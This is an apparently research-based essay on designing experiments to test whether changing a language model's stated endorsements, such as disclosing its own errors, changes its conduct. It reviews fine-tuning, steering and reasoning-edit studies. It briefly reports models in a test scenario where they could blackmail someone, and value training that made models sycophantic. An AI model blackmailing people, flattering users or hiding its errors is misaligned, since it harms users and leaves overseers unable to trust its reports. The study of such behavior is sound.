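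In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) answer that changing behavior is not the only valid goal, and that changes in norms, attitudes and beliefs matter for problems that need collective action and new policy. They also say, citing Webb and Sheeran, that effects on intentions and behavior are correlated across treatments. They deliberately chose actions that people rated as easy, for which the gap between intention and behavior should be smaller, and they argue that measuring every behavior in such a large comparison would cost too much. A cheaper test of intentions can identify which messages are worth testing on behavior.

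On the factual question, Sinclair and colleagues have the better case. In the 2006 trials, the effects on intention and behavior correlated at .57, and O'Keefe compared message versions and found that one version's advantage over another was very similar for both outcomes. But the .57 comes from comparing different programs, with the problems that entails, and most of the trials concerned health. Dablander and colleagues could fairly say that the link is unproven for demanding climate actions.

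They are also right about how Sinclair and colleagues described their results. The original article states that feedback about people's carbon footprints "failed to motivate behavior change", but the experiment measured only intentions, so it can't show whether behavior changed.

An earlier experiment measured both an intention and a behavior. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 treatments or to a control group that read a literary passage. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid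 for a real tree for each page completed.

A treatment meant to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain for that outcome. The largest gains in belief and policy support were 2.3% and 2.6%. No treatment increased tree planting, and four appeared to reduce it. Those four included the treatments that most increased belief, policy support and willingness to share.

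That is weaker support for Dablander and colleagues than it seems, because the treatments that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience before the number task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five treatments appeared to increase tree planting, although some of the negative effects remained. This analysis was exploratory, and they say that others should test whether the result holds for behaviors that take little time, such as donating.

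The intention and the behavior also concerned different acts. Being willing to post a fact about meat is not the same as intending to screen numbers for half an hour, so a person's failure to do the screening is not an intention–behavior gap of the kind Webb and Sheeran studied. To measure such a gap, the researchers would have had to ask how many pages each person intended to complete, or check whether she posted the fact. The experiment does show that a message's effect on an intention to do something easy can be a bad guide to its effect on a different, more demanding behavior.

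In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) criticize Sinclair's experiment for relying only on intentions and the 63-country study for concentrating on individual acts such as tree planting. They tested 17 treatments on 31,324 people in the United States. The most consistently effective treatment, which stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part, increased climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. However, the outcomes for advocacy aimed at the public included commitments to share information and attend demonstrations, and committing to attend a demonstration is closer to intending to go than to going.

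## Designing the same experiment for a language model

A researcher can use the basic design of the trials of intentions to test whether an AI system's endorsements affect its conduct. Suppose a company's coding assistant, when asked, endorses telling users about its own errors. To measure its conduct, the researcher writes tasks in which the assistant takes over a half-finished program that contains an error from its own earlier work, and counts how often its final report mentions the error.

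| Human trial | Language-model experiment |
|---|---|
| A person | One trained copy of the model, if the treatment is further training |
| Her intention to exercise | The stated endorsement of disclosing errors |
| A leaflet in favor of exercise | A statement in the prompt, further training, a change to the model's internal activity, or an edit to its written reasoning |
| The control group | Copies of the same model that get a neutral version of the treatment |
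| The intention questions (manipulation check) | Questions about the endorsement that the treatment did not include |
| A delay of weeks or months | A fresh conversation, or a different role or setting |
| Exercise | How often the model discloses errors in tasks that resemble nothing in the treatment |

The experiment has no exact equivalent of a person. A trial with 500 adults includes 500 different people, while 500 answers from one model all come from the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. But copies of a model are identical before the treatment, so random assignment has no differences to even out. Copies also don't drop out, whereas more than three-quarters of the Sheffield students did.

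The researcher can also ask one copy of the model about its endorsements and give the tasks to another copy that never saw the questions. This avoids the question–behavior effect and requires only computing time, whereas a human trial would need many extra participants.

### Measuring the endorsement and the conduct

A model can repeat a sentence it has just been trained on, so the manipulation check needs new wording and new situations. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models to give low ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, to statements expressing one value, such as achievement, while keeping their usual ratings for nine other values. They then had the models rate statements that were not in the training data, which showed whether the change extended beyond the training examples and whether it was limited to the chosen value.

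The behavior measured should match the behavior endorsed as closely as a good exercise questionnaire matches the exercise. If an assistant endorses disclosing its errors but flatters users, that isn't a gap between endorsement and conduct. The experiment also has to measure what the model does rather than ask it more questions. Nie and colleagues looked for effects on models' verdicts about Reddit users who had asked whether they behaved badly, but these are judgments of other people's conduct, so they are closer to attitudes. The same team also had models play text-based games, where the choices are at least the model's own.

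The closest completed experiment to the one described here has a similar limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or worthy. For the behavioral tasks, the researchers did not have the models generate text. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to prepared responses, for example "I don't know" among the options of a factual question. This method is precise and takes little compute, but a model that assigns a higher probability to a response in a list may not produce it when it writes freely.

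If people or other models grade free text, they shouldn't know which group it came from. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, showed judges pairs of essays, translations and other texts without the part of the prompt that differed. The judges saw each pair in both orders, in case they favored whichever text came first.

### Four ways to change an endorsement

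The easiest treatment is to add a statement to the prompt. The researcher can put it in the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's messages, or write it as if the model had said it earlier in the conversation. But developers train assistants to follow their prompts, so "You always tell users about your errors" works as an order. If the model then discloses more errors, the experiment may have shown only that it follows instructions.

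A first-person sentence in an earlier reply is less like an order, but it can still influence what comes next, because language models produce text that fits the text before it. Researchers can test for this by attributing the same sentence to the user or to another assistant. If disclosures rise just as much, mentioning the topic was enough to raise them. A long description can also give away the answers to the manipulation check. Wu and colleagues compared training against prompts that described a character in 58 to 84 words, and they point out that these descriptions name some of the patterns their questionnaire measures.

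Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, requires no statement in the prompt. The researcher might write several hundred replies in which the assistant endorses disclosing its errors, and train the model to produce them. Often she trains only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

This treatment is fat-handed in the same way as many human ones. Training changes whatever weights make the sentences more likely, and those changes may also make disclosure more likely even if the endorsement plays no part. The risk is greatest when the sentences describe the conduct, as in "When I break something, I mention it in my report," which is close to an example of such a report. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, training on descriptions that named actions carried over to later judgments better than training on descriptions of restraint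 or rule-following, possibly because sentences about actions partly teach the actions. Training only on accurate descriptions of what the model already does would not avoid the problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model on records of its own behavior also changed that behavior.

She can reduce the risk by screening the examples. Wu and colleagues used 343 replies for nearly every belief, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them. None of the questionnaire's 576 answer options appeared word for word in the training text. Removing the test items that most resembled the training material changed the estimated shift by at most 2.2 percentage points.

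Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, but leaves its weights the same. The researcher records the activations for texts that endorse disclosure and for texts that reject it, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. She can then add the resulting direction to the activations of an untrained model while it runs. This adds no sentence to the prompt that the model could treat as an order.

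But texts that endorse disclosure may also be more apologetic or cautious than texts that reject it, in which case steering along the direction would add those qualities too. Very strong steering can also disrupt the model's output in general, so the researcher should test a random direction of the same size and a direction for an unrelated value.

She also has to choose a layer and a strength. Wu and colleagues tried three of each, for nine combinations. If she reports only the best of the nine, she overstates the effect, as reviews of only successful trials do, because the best result is probably partly due to luck. She can avoid this by choosing the combination on one set of questions and reporting its effect on another.

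The remaining treatment applies to models that reason in writing before they answer. The researcher stops the model partway through its reasoning, inserts or deletes a sentence such as "I should tell the user about this", and lets it continue. Of the four treatments, this one comes closest to changing an intention just before the action.

However, an inserted sentence may have no effect simply because it is out of place. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning of models in a test scenario where the models could blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or copied from other reasoning had small and unstable effects. Sentences that the model itself produced had larger effects. To get these, the researchers had the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation with the desired meaning.

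After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stopped reappearing, and estimated its effect only from reasoning in which it never came back.

An edit to a model's reasoning can also supply the decision along with the reason for it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small maze and moved parts of its reasoning from one decision to another. The model's next move followed the transplanted text. This shows that the action depends on the written reasoning, but because reasoning about a maze often contains the move itself, it doesn't show that the action depends on any statement of value in that reasoning.

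In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used other models to revise either a model's reasoning or its finished advice to better match the values the model had stated. Revising only the reasoning hardly improved the match, while revising the advice clearly improved it. But the advice was the conduct the researchers were measuring, so rewriting it can't show whether stated values affect conduct.

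### With the statement in view and in a fresh conversation

Language models don't remember earlier conversations unless the developer adds memory. If the assistant answers a question about disclosure and then gets a task in the same conversation, its answer is part of the text it continues. It may act in line with that answer for the same reason it keeps using a name or format from earlier. Giving the task in a fresh conversation removes the answer and leaves only the treatment.

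The researcher should therefore measure conduct both ways, in treated and untreated copies. Suppose treated copies disclose errors 14 points more often than untreated copies right after answering the questions, but only 6 points more often in a fresh conversation. Then 8 of the 14 points depend on having the statement in view. The company's users will rarely ask the assistant about its values before giving it work, so the 6 points are the better guide to ordinary use. The gap could instead be smaller right after the questions, because the questions alone might prompt untreated copies to disclose errors, which would hide a real effect of the treatment.

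Starting a fresh conversation also removes any statement the researcher put in the earlier one. If the treatment is a prompt, she can keep the system prompt and leave out only the earlier questions and answers. This still doesn't show that the prompt has a lasting effect, because the statement stays in the model's context throughout.

A language model's weights don't change between conversations, so waiting three months, as in a human trial, would achieve nothing if the company didn't update the model. The closest equivalent to a fading intention is an endorsement that weakens in a new setting. Wu and colleagues trained their models in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counselor, then repeated the questionnaire without that role and with a standard assistant prompt. The shift in the models' answers shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size. A natural next step would be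 to test whether the shift lasts through a long conversation, which they did not do.

### Comparison groups

Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original isn't enough, because fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the endorsement. In repeated training runs, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuned models always gave more harmful answers than the originals, even after training on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. In three of Wu and colleagues' models, training on emotionally neutral replies raised the share of answers expressing the belief of being worthy by 14 to 24 percentage points. If the researchers had compared the models trained on that belief with the originals alone, they would have credited the belief with changes that neutral training also produces.

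One comparison group should get neutral fine-tuning, with the same situations and the same amount of text but no endorsement. Nie and colleagues matched their control models even more closely, training them on the same survey questions with every rating unchanged, so the only intended difference was the ratings for the chosen value.

Another group should train on the same sentences attributed to someone else. The model learns to complete a report that Sam thought "I would want the user to know", instead of learning to give that reply itself. If both versions change behavior equally, the first-person form has no additional effect. Learning about Sam can also change how a model answers about itself, as it did for Wu and colleagues, which complicates the comparison. The researcher therefore has to measure the endorsement in this group too. She should also keep the format of the examples the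 same in both groups, which Wu and colleagues did not entirely manage.

Another group trains only on examples of the assistant reporting its errors, with no statements about values. This group shows how much training can change the conduct directly. It also tests for influence in the opposite direction, where a model that learns to report its errors then starts to endorse reporting them.

Finally, the experiment needs a positive control, a treatment that should change the conduct if the measurement works, such as an explicit instruction to report every error. Without it, a researcher who found no effect couldn't tell whether the endorsement had no influence, the tasks left no room for change, or the graders missed a change. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would produce better work when promised outcomes they had ranked highly, and found no reliable improvement. When the prompt urged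 the models to do well, the same judges noticed better work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Tasks or judges that were insensitive to quality therefore can't explain why the promised outcomes failed to improve the work.

If the untreated model already endorses disclosure on 98% of questions, a treatment can barely raise that rate, which also limits what the experiment can detect. Nie and colleagues' models rated most values highly from the start, and training them to give even higher ratings affected their judgments less than training them to give lower ones. With an assistant that endorses nearly everything its developers approve of, the researcher may have to weaken an endorsement and see whether the assistant's conduct gets worse.

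### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The first column of percentages gives the share of held-out questions (ones not used in training) on which the model endorses disclosing its errors. The second gives the share of held-out tasks on which it discloses the error, measured in fresh conversations.

| Treatment | Endorses disclosure | Discloses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral fine-tuning | 50% | 60% |
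| Fine-tuning on first-person statements | 85% | 66% |
| The same statements, attributed to Sam | 60% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on the conduct alone | 55% | 90% |
| Neutral fine-tuning plus an explicit instruction | not measured | 92% |

Compared with neutral fine-tuning, the first-person statements raised endorsement by 85 − 50 = 35 points and conduct by 66 − 60 = 6 points. Conduct therefore rose by about 6 / 35 = 0.17 points for each point of endorsement.

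The instruction raised the conduct by 32 points, about five times as much as the first-person statements did, so the tasks left plenty of room for a larger effect. The statements about Sam raised the endorsement by 10 points and the conduct by 2. That ratio of 0.20 is close to the 0.17 for the first-person statements, as one would expect if conduct followed the endorsement however the training changed it. If the statements about Sam had also raised the conduct by 6 points, the whole effect could have come from reading about disclosure. Training on the conduct alone raised disclosure by 30 points but the endorsement by only 5, so in this example the model's endorsements barely follow its conduct.

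The ratio of 0.17 is calculated as if the endorsement caused all 6 points, just as the ratio of 0.55 for the 2006 trials is calculated as if intention caused the whole change in behavior. The training may have produced some of those 6 points without acting through the endorsement.

### Why d is misleading here

It is tempting to convert the 6 points to *d* and compare it with the human figure of 0.36. If the researcher treats each task as one observation, scored 1 for disclosure and 0 for silence, the standard deviation depends only on the percentage *p*:

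SD = √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

The standard deviation is 0.49 at 60% and 0.47 at 66%, or about 0.48 for the two together. So *d* = 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.12, a very small effect.

Now suppose she scores each copy by its average result on 100 tasks. If the results are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by √100 = 10, to 0.048, and *d* becomes 0.06 / 0.048 = 1.2. That would be a very large effect by the usual convention, three times the human figure, even though the model discloses errors exactly as often as before. With 400 tasks per score, *d* would be about 2.5.

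The results are unlikely to be fully independent, which changes the answer again. Several tasks may involve the same kind of program, for example. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a formula for this from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With *n* = 100 and a correlation of only .05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 100 answers are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. The *d* for the average is then 0.51 rather than 1.2.

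In the exercise and drinking trials, the standard deviation measured how much people differ from one another, so a *d* of 0.36 expresses the effect relative to ordinary variation in human behavior. In the model experiment, the standard deviation mostly depends on how many answers the researcher chose to average, so her *d* can't be compared with 0.36, whether it is 0.12 or 1.2. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that a model's answers often vary less than people's do, which can distort effect sizes even when both answer the same questionnaire.

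Dividing one *d* by another doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio depends on how many answers are averaged into each score. On single answers, *d* is 0.81 for the change in endorsement and 0.12 for the change in conduct, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to the ratio in points. If the researcher averages 25 questions for each endorsement score and 100 tasks for each conduct score, the values rise to about 4.0 and 1.2, and the ratio doubles to 0.31. She does better to report the changes in percentage points, with their uncertainty, next to the 32 points that the explicit instruction produced.

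### Training runs as the unit of replication

Suppose the researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model on the first-person statements and another on neutral text, then gives each copy 1,000 tasks. The 6-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 10 points. This looks like solid evidence that the statements worked.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the tasks and answers. It shows that these two copies differ, but not that the statements made them differ. Similarly, a psychologist who gave the leaflet to one woman and nothing to another, then recorded each woman's exercise on 1,000 days, would learn precisely how much the two women differ but almost nothing about the leaflet. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication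 for the mistake of analyzing single responses as if they were independent participants.

Two training runs can give different models even when their data and settings are the same. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that typically determines the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between versions. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between runs was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

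If disclosure rates varied this much from run to run, the difference between two copies trained on the same neutral text would have a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 = 6.2 points. A 6-point difference would therefore not be unusual.

To learn whether the statements had an effect, the researcher has to repeat the training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs in each group:

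*n* ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the difference to detect. The other numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With σ = 4.4 and Δ = 6, she needs about 12 runs per group. With σ = 2, the formula gives only 3, but it underestimates the number needed when groups are this small because it treats σ as known.

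The variation between runs differs a lot between experiments. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, five runs on the same data gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found large variation in accuracy on some language tasks and little on others. The four models that Wu and colleagues trained with three seeds each were steadier, and their average shift differed between seeds by less than 3 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found close agreement among five runs, each on a different random selection of training documents, although only for one model in one setting. The researcher can't assume that her case will be as stable, so she should run a small pilot with her own measure of conduct.

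She then calculates one disclosure rate for each copy and compares the rates of the two groups. With very few copies, common statistical corrections for grouped answers produce too many false positives. *GYROval* reports that a comparison of 11 to 20 models at the 5% level can produce them 8% to 12% of the time. A permutation test avoids this problem. It counts how many ways of dividing the copies into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three copies per group there are 20 possible divisions, so even if every treated copy disclosed more errors than every neutral one, chance alone would produce that result 1 time in 20. With five copies per group, it would do so 1 time in 252.

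Prompts, steering and edited reasoning involve no new training runs. To claim a general effect, the researcher needs to repeat the experiment with changes to things such as the wording of the statement, the texts used to calculate the steering direction, and the tasks. A result based on thousands of answers but only one sentence may be true only of that sentence.

Even if researchers repeat the fine-tuning many times, every run starts from the same original model, whose training also involved chance. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took seven models that differed only in the random seed of their original training and fine-tuned each one 14 times. The original seed explained about 90% of the variance in how the fine-tuned models handled new cases. That figure is exaggerated because the seven were chosen to differ widely, but in a random sample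 of 43 the original seeds still mattered more than the fine-tuning seeds. One original model is enough for a company that only wants to know about its own assistant, but drawing conclusions about language models in general requires several, preferably from different developers.

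## What experiments on language models have found

Some studies only compare what language models say with what they do, without trying to change either. *Mind the value-action gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests whether the values that models state match the actions they choose, according to Zhou and Ackerman. Andric (2025) found that models claimed 77.5% altruism but showed 65.6%. Such a gap is a reason for caution about relying on a model's description of itself, but it does not show whether changing the description would change the behavior. Similarly, a survey of people who exercise less than they intend does not show whether a stronger intention would help.

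### Training the words and testing the deeds

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, first compared models' stated views with their choices in described situations, then changed the models' endorsements. They wrote 1,225 pairs of questions. The "word" question in each pair asks for a view, such as whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The "deed" question describes a situation, such as a summer camp counselor planning activities, and asks whether the model will organize a competitive obstacle course or a team challenge. Each question has two options, so random answers would match in half of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched in 76% of pairs and Llama-2-7B-Chat's in 49%.

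The researchers used the 624 question pairs about opinions and about values with no ethically right answer. They recorded each model's answers, then trained it to give the opposite answers, either to the word questions alone or to the deed questions alone. Answers to the questions used in training changed far more often than answers to the questions paired with them.

The answers that changed were often ones that should have stayed the same. Suppose a model says that children should cooperate and, as the counselor, picks the team challenge. If training reverses its stated view and its actions follow its words, it should switch to the obstacle course. But if it had said "cooperate" and picked the obstacle course all along, its choice should stay the same, because it already agrees with the new view. Xu and colleagues found that a substantial share of the untrained answers moved away from the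 trained view. They had no control group trained on neutral material, but this comparison partly serves as a control. It suggests that part of the change in actions came from the disturbance of further training rather than from the new endorsement.

Three chat models gave matching answers to 71%, 62% and 53% of the pairs after training on the questions alone. Adding generated situations to the training raised this to 86%, 69% and 63%. But those situations resembled the deed questions, so this version probably taught the models some of the conduct directly. The "deeds" in this study are answers to multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, so they are closer to statements of intention than to conduct.

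Nie and colleagues also changed an endorsement, and they measured the size of the change. Their 594 survey statements express ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and conformity. For each value, they trained one copy of the model to rate that value's statements 1 out of 6 and compared it with a control copy that kept all its usual ratings.

In the Reddit test, models judge whether a user behaved badly. The researchers had a language model label each post with a value and with the verdicts that people who cared more or less about that value would give. For example, one person refuses to lend a friend a large sum because it would put her own finances at risk. Someone who cares a lot about security would say she did nothing wrong, while someone who cares less might blame her. Two people checked 290 of the labels and rated them mostly reasonable.

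The researchers then measured how far the training moved the model's probabilities toward the verdict of the less committed person. Their score adds the probability lost by one verdict to the probability gained by its opposite, so a score of 20 can mean that 10 points of probability moved from one to the other.

| | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in ratings of the chosen value (1–6 scale) | 2.26 | 2.39 | 2.57 |
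| Average change in ratings of other values | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Shift in verdicts (score) | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Endorsements fell by similar amounts in all three models, but verdicts moved almost four times as far in Qwen3 as in Falcon3. If a given change in endorsement always produced the same change in judgment, the last row would vary almost as little across the models as the first.

The results also varied by value. Five values, including achievement and security, shifted verdicts in the expected direction in every model. Power did so significantly only in Llama. For conformity, the ratings fell but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models, with scores between −2.4 and −3.6. Most of the conformity statements described following rules or showing restraint. When the researchers had a language model rewrite them as descriptions of actions, the scores rose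 to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting the statements for three other values in the opposite direction lowered their scores. In Qwen3, the score for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) fell from 14.6 to −11.8. The value and the trained ratings were meant to be the same in both versions, so the verdicts depended on how the statements were worded as well as on the value they expressed.

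In Nie and colleagues' text-based games, players earn points for reaching goals. Training models to rate achievement low reduced game scores relative to the control in all three models, by 7.3, 3.1 and 9.6 points. Tests of general knowledge and arithmetic showed no severe loss of ability, so general damage from the training probably does not explain the lower scores. Training models to rate power low had no consistent effect, with game scores changing by +6.6, −2.2 and −5.2. The survey statements about power mostly concern legitimate influence and status, which may have little to do with winning these games.

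For these results, the researchers trained one copy of each model for each value. The significance tests for the Reddit verdicts treat posts as the independent cases, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The larger effects, which appear for several values and in all three models, are therefore more convincing than any single score.

### From "I'm incapable" to "I don't know"

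Wu and colleagues tested behavior much less related to the training examples. The reactions in those examples expressed six beliefs from cognitive behavioral therapy, in three opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable.

To check whether the belief had changed, the researchers wrote a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinicians who did not know the answer key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The researchers then tested five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker would cope with an event or explain why it happened. All ten models chose the reply expressing the trained belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points. On average, the share rose from 17% to between 31% and 41%.

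Training changed which specific beliefs the models expressed, not only how gloomy or cheerful they were. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, 46% to 52% expressed that exact belief, compared with 33% if replies were split evenly among the three beliefs with that tone. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

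The main conduct tests covered three of the ten models, using all three training runs of Llama 3.1 8B and one run each of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. One task used 817 factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" added as an option. The researchers looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions had answered correctly without that option. The table gives the average probability each version assigned to "I don't know" on those questions.

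| Model | Trained on "incapable" | Trained on "capable" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

This is the best evidence so far that training a model on first-person statements can change what it does on an unrelated task. The two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly without the extra option, so the training had not made one of them know less. The models are also unlikely to have learned to say "I don't know" from the examples. The phrase appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet the "worthless" training had a smaller effect on this task.

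However, the three-to-sixfold difference is between two opposite treatments, like comparing a leaflet that encourages exercise with one that discourages it. Without the probability for a neutrally trained copy, we can't tell how much of the difference came from "incapable" raising the probability and how much from "capable" lowering it. The ratios also make the effect look larger than the absolute differences do, which range from about 7 to 17 percentage points.

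One other prediction held in every set of trained models. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely than those trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own, by 12.5 to 15.3 points in Llama and Qwen3 and by 6.9 points in Gemma. But the researchers tested 17 measures, and many of the others changed with the tone of the training, regardless of the specific belief. For example, models trained on any of the three negative beliefs gave lower confidence ratings and did worse on questions about social situations. Willingness to accept an unfair division changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. So specific beliefs seem to explain a few of the changes in behavior, and a generally negative or positive manner seems to explain many of the rest.

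### What else the training changed

Wu and colleagues also trained copies of three models on emotionally neutral replies. In every comparison, the belief training raised the belief it targeted more than the neutral training did. The neutral training also made the models choose "worthy" much more often, but the belief training raised the rate by 5 to 17 points more.

Neutral training also changed behavior. Wu and colleagues gave models 40 messages from users in distress. After neutral training, Llama suggested seeking help 33 points less often than the original model did, and Qwen3 23 points less often. The researchers attribute this to training a model to talk like an ordinary person.

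Another check raises doubts about what the questionnaire measures. The researchers had Llama score the same replies after the bare prompt "Say something" and subtracted those scores from its scores in the described situations. This reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6.1, and the shift no longer clearly favored the trained belief over others with the same tone. Much of the change therefore came from Llama becoming more likely to produce sentences of a certain kind in any situation. This could still be called a belief, since some people hold a low opinion of themselves whatever the situation, but it makes the answers look less like judgments about each event.

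The researchers presented the same sentences in four ways to test whether the speaker matters. The table shows how many points each version added to the model's choice of the trained belief on questions not used in training.

| How the sentences appeared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| As the thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
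| As entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Training on the model's own replies had the largest effect, and training on Sam's thoughts had about four-fifths as much. The thought record is also written in the first person, but it had less effect than the sentences about Sam, so producing the sentence as a reply seems to matter more than the word "I". Training on one speaker changed how models judged others, including Jordan, who appeared in none of the examples. This suggests that much of what the models learned was about how people in general react. The conduct results come from models trained on their own replies, so they don't show whether training on Sam's thoughts would have made a model say "I don't know" as often.

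The researchers also used activation steering as a partial test of the same shift, without any training on sentences. For each belief, they measured the average change that training had made to the model's internal activity on 12 questions, then added that change to the original model's activity. This clearly moved answers to the other questions toward the belief in 7 of the 9 combinations of layer and strength for Llama, and in 5 of 9 each for Qwen3 and Gemma. The largest shifts were 13.9 points in Llama, 5.8 in Qwen3 and 7.5 in Gemma, between 30% and 60% of the effect of training, though each is the best of nine attempts. The researchers scored steering only on the questionnaire, not on the conduct tasks. The results therefore show that a single direction in the model's activity accounts for part of the change in its answers, but not that the direction changes what the model does.

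At least one version of a prompt containing the belief reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 combinations of four models (the same three and Qwen3.5 9B) and four tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the belief, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the changes. The sizes of the effects fit that conclusion less well. In Llama, stating the belief in one sentence increased giving up on hard problems by 33.5 points, while training increased it by 13.0. In Qwen3, prompts increased "I don't know" answers by at most 2.2 points, while training increased them by 15.8. If the belief alone caused the changes, prompting and training should differ this much only if they changed the belief by very different amounts. The model may also treat a prompt that describes an incapable person as an instruction to play one.

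Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found side effects from a different kind of training. They took existing pairs of replies to the same request, kept those in which only one reply expressed a chosen value, such as honesty, and trained models to prefer that reply. They did this for 15 values in eight models from three families. The examples show a value in use rather than describe oneself, so the method trains conduct directly instead of changing an endorsement.

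Training for one value led models to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive values made models safer. Each of the 15 values made their language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic. If a model trained for honesty became safer, a researcher could not tell whether the cause was honesty or another value that changed with it. The labels were also imperfect. When people checked a sample of the preferred replies, they found the target value in 77% on average, but in only 38% for empathy.

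### Preferences that models already had

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences that models already expressed would affect how well the models worked, without trying to change those preferences. Seven models first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 60 people from a certain country, or between policy proposals. From these choices the researchers calculated each model's ranking of the options, which correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had held back.

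Each model then wrote essays, translations, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. If the model's preferences worked as incentives, the version with the higher-ranked outcome should have produced better texts.

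It did not. The table shows how often three other models, acting as judges, preferred the first-named version. It leaves out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes.

| Comparison | First version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome vs. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome vs. a standard charitable outcome | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
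| Request for maximum effort vs. no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" vs. "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The researchers also found that a larger gap between two outcomes in the ranking did not make a win more likely. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either. The confidence interval in the first row still allows a small effect, but not one close to the effect of asking for effort.

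Other experiments have found that models' behavior follows their existing preferences. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues, in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The task performance results agree with the null result for writing quality, and the findings together suggest that whether preferences predict behavior depends on the kind of behavior.

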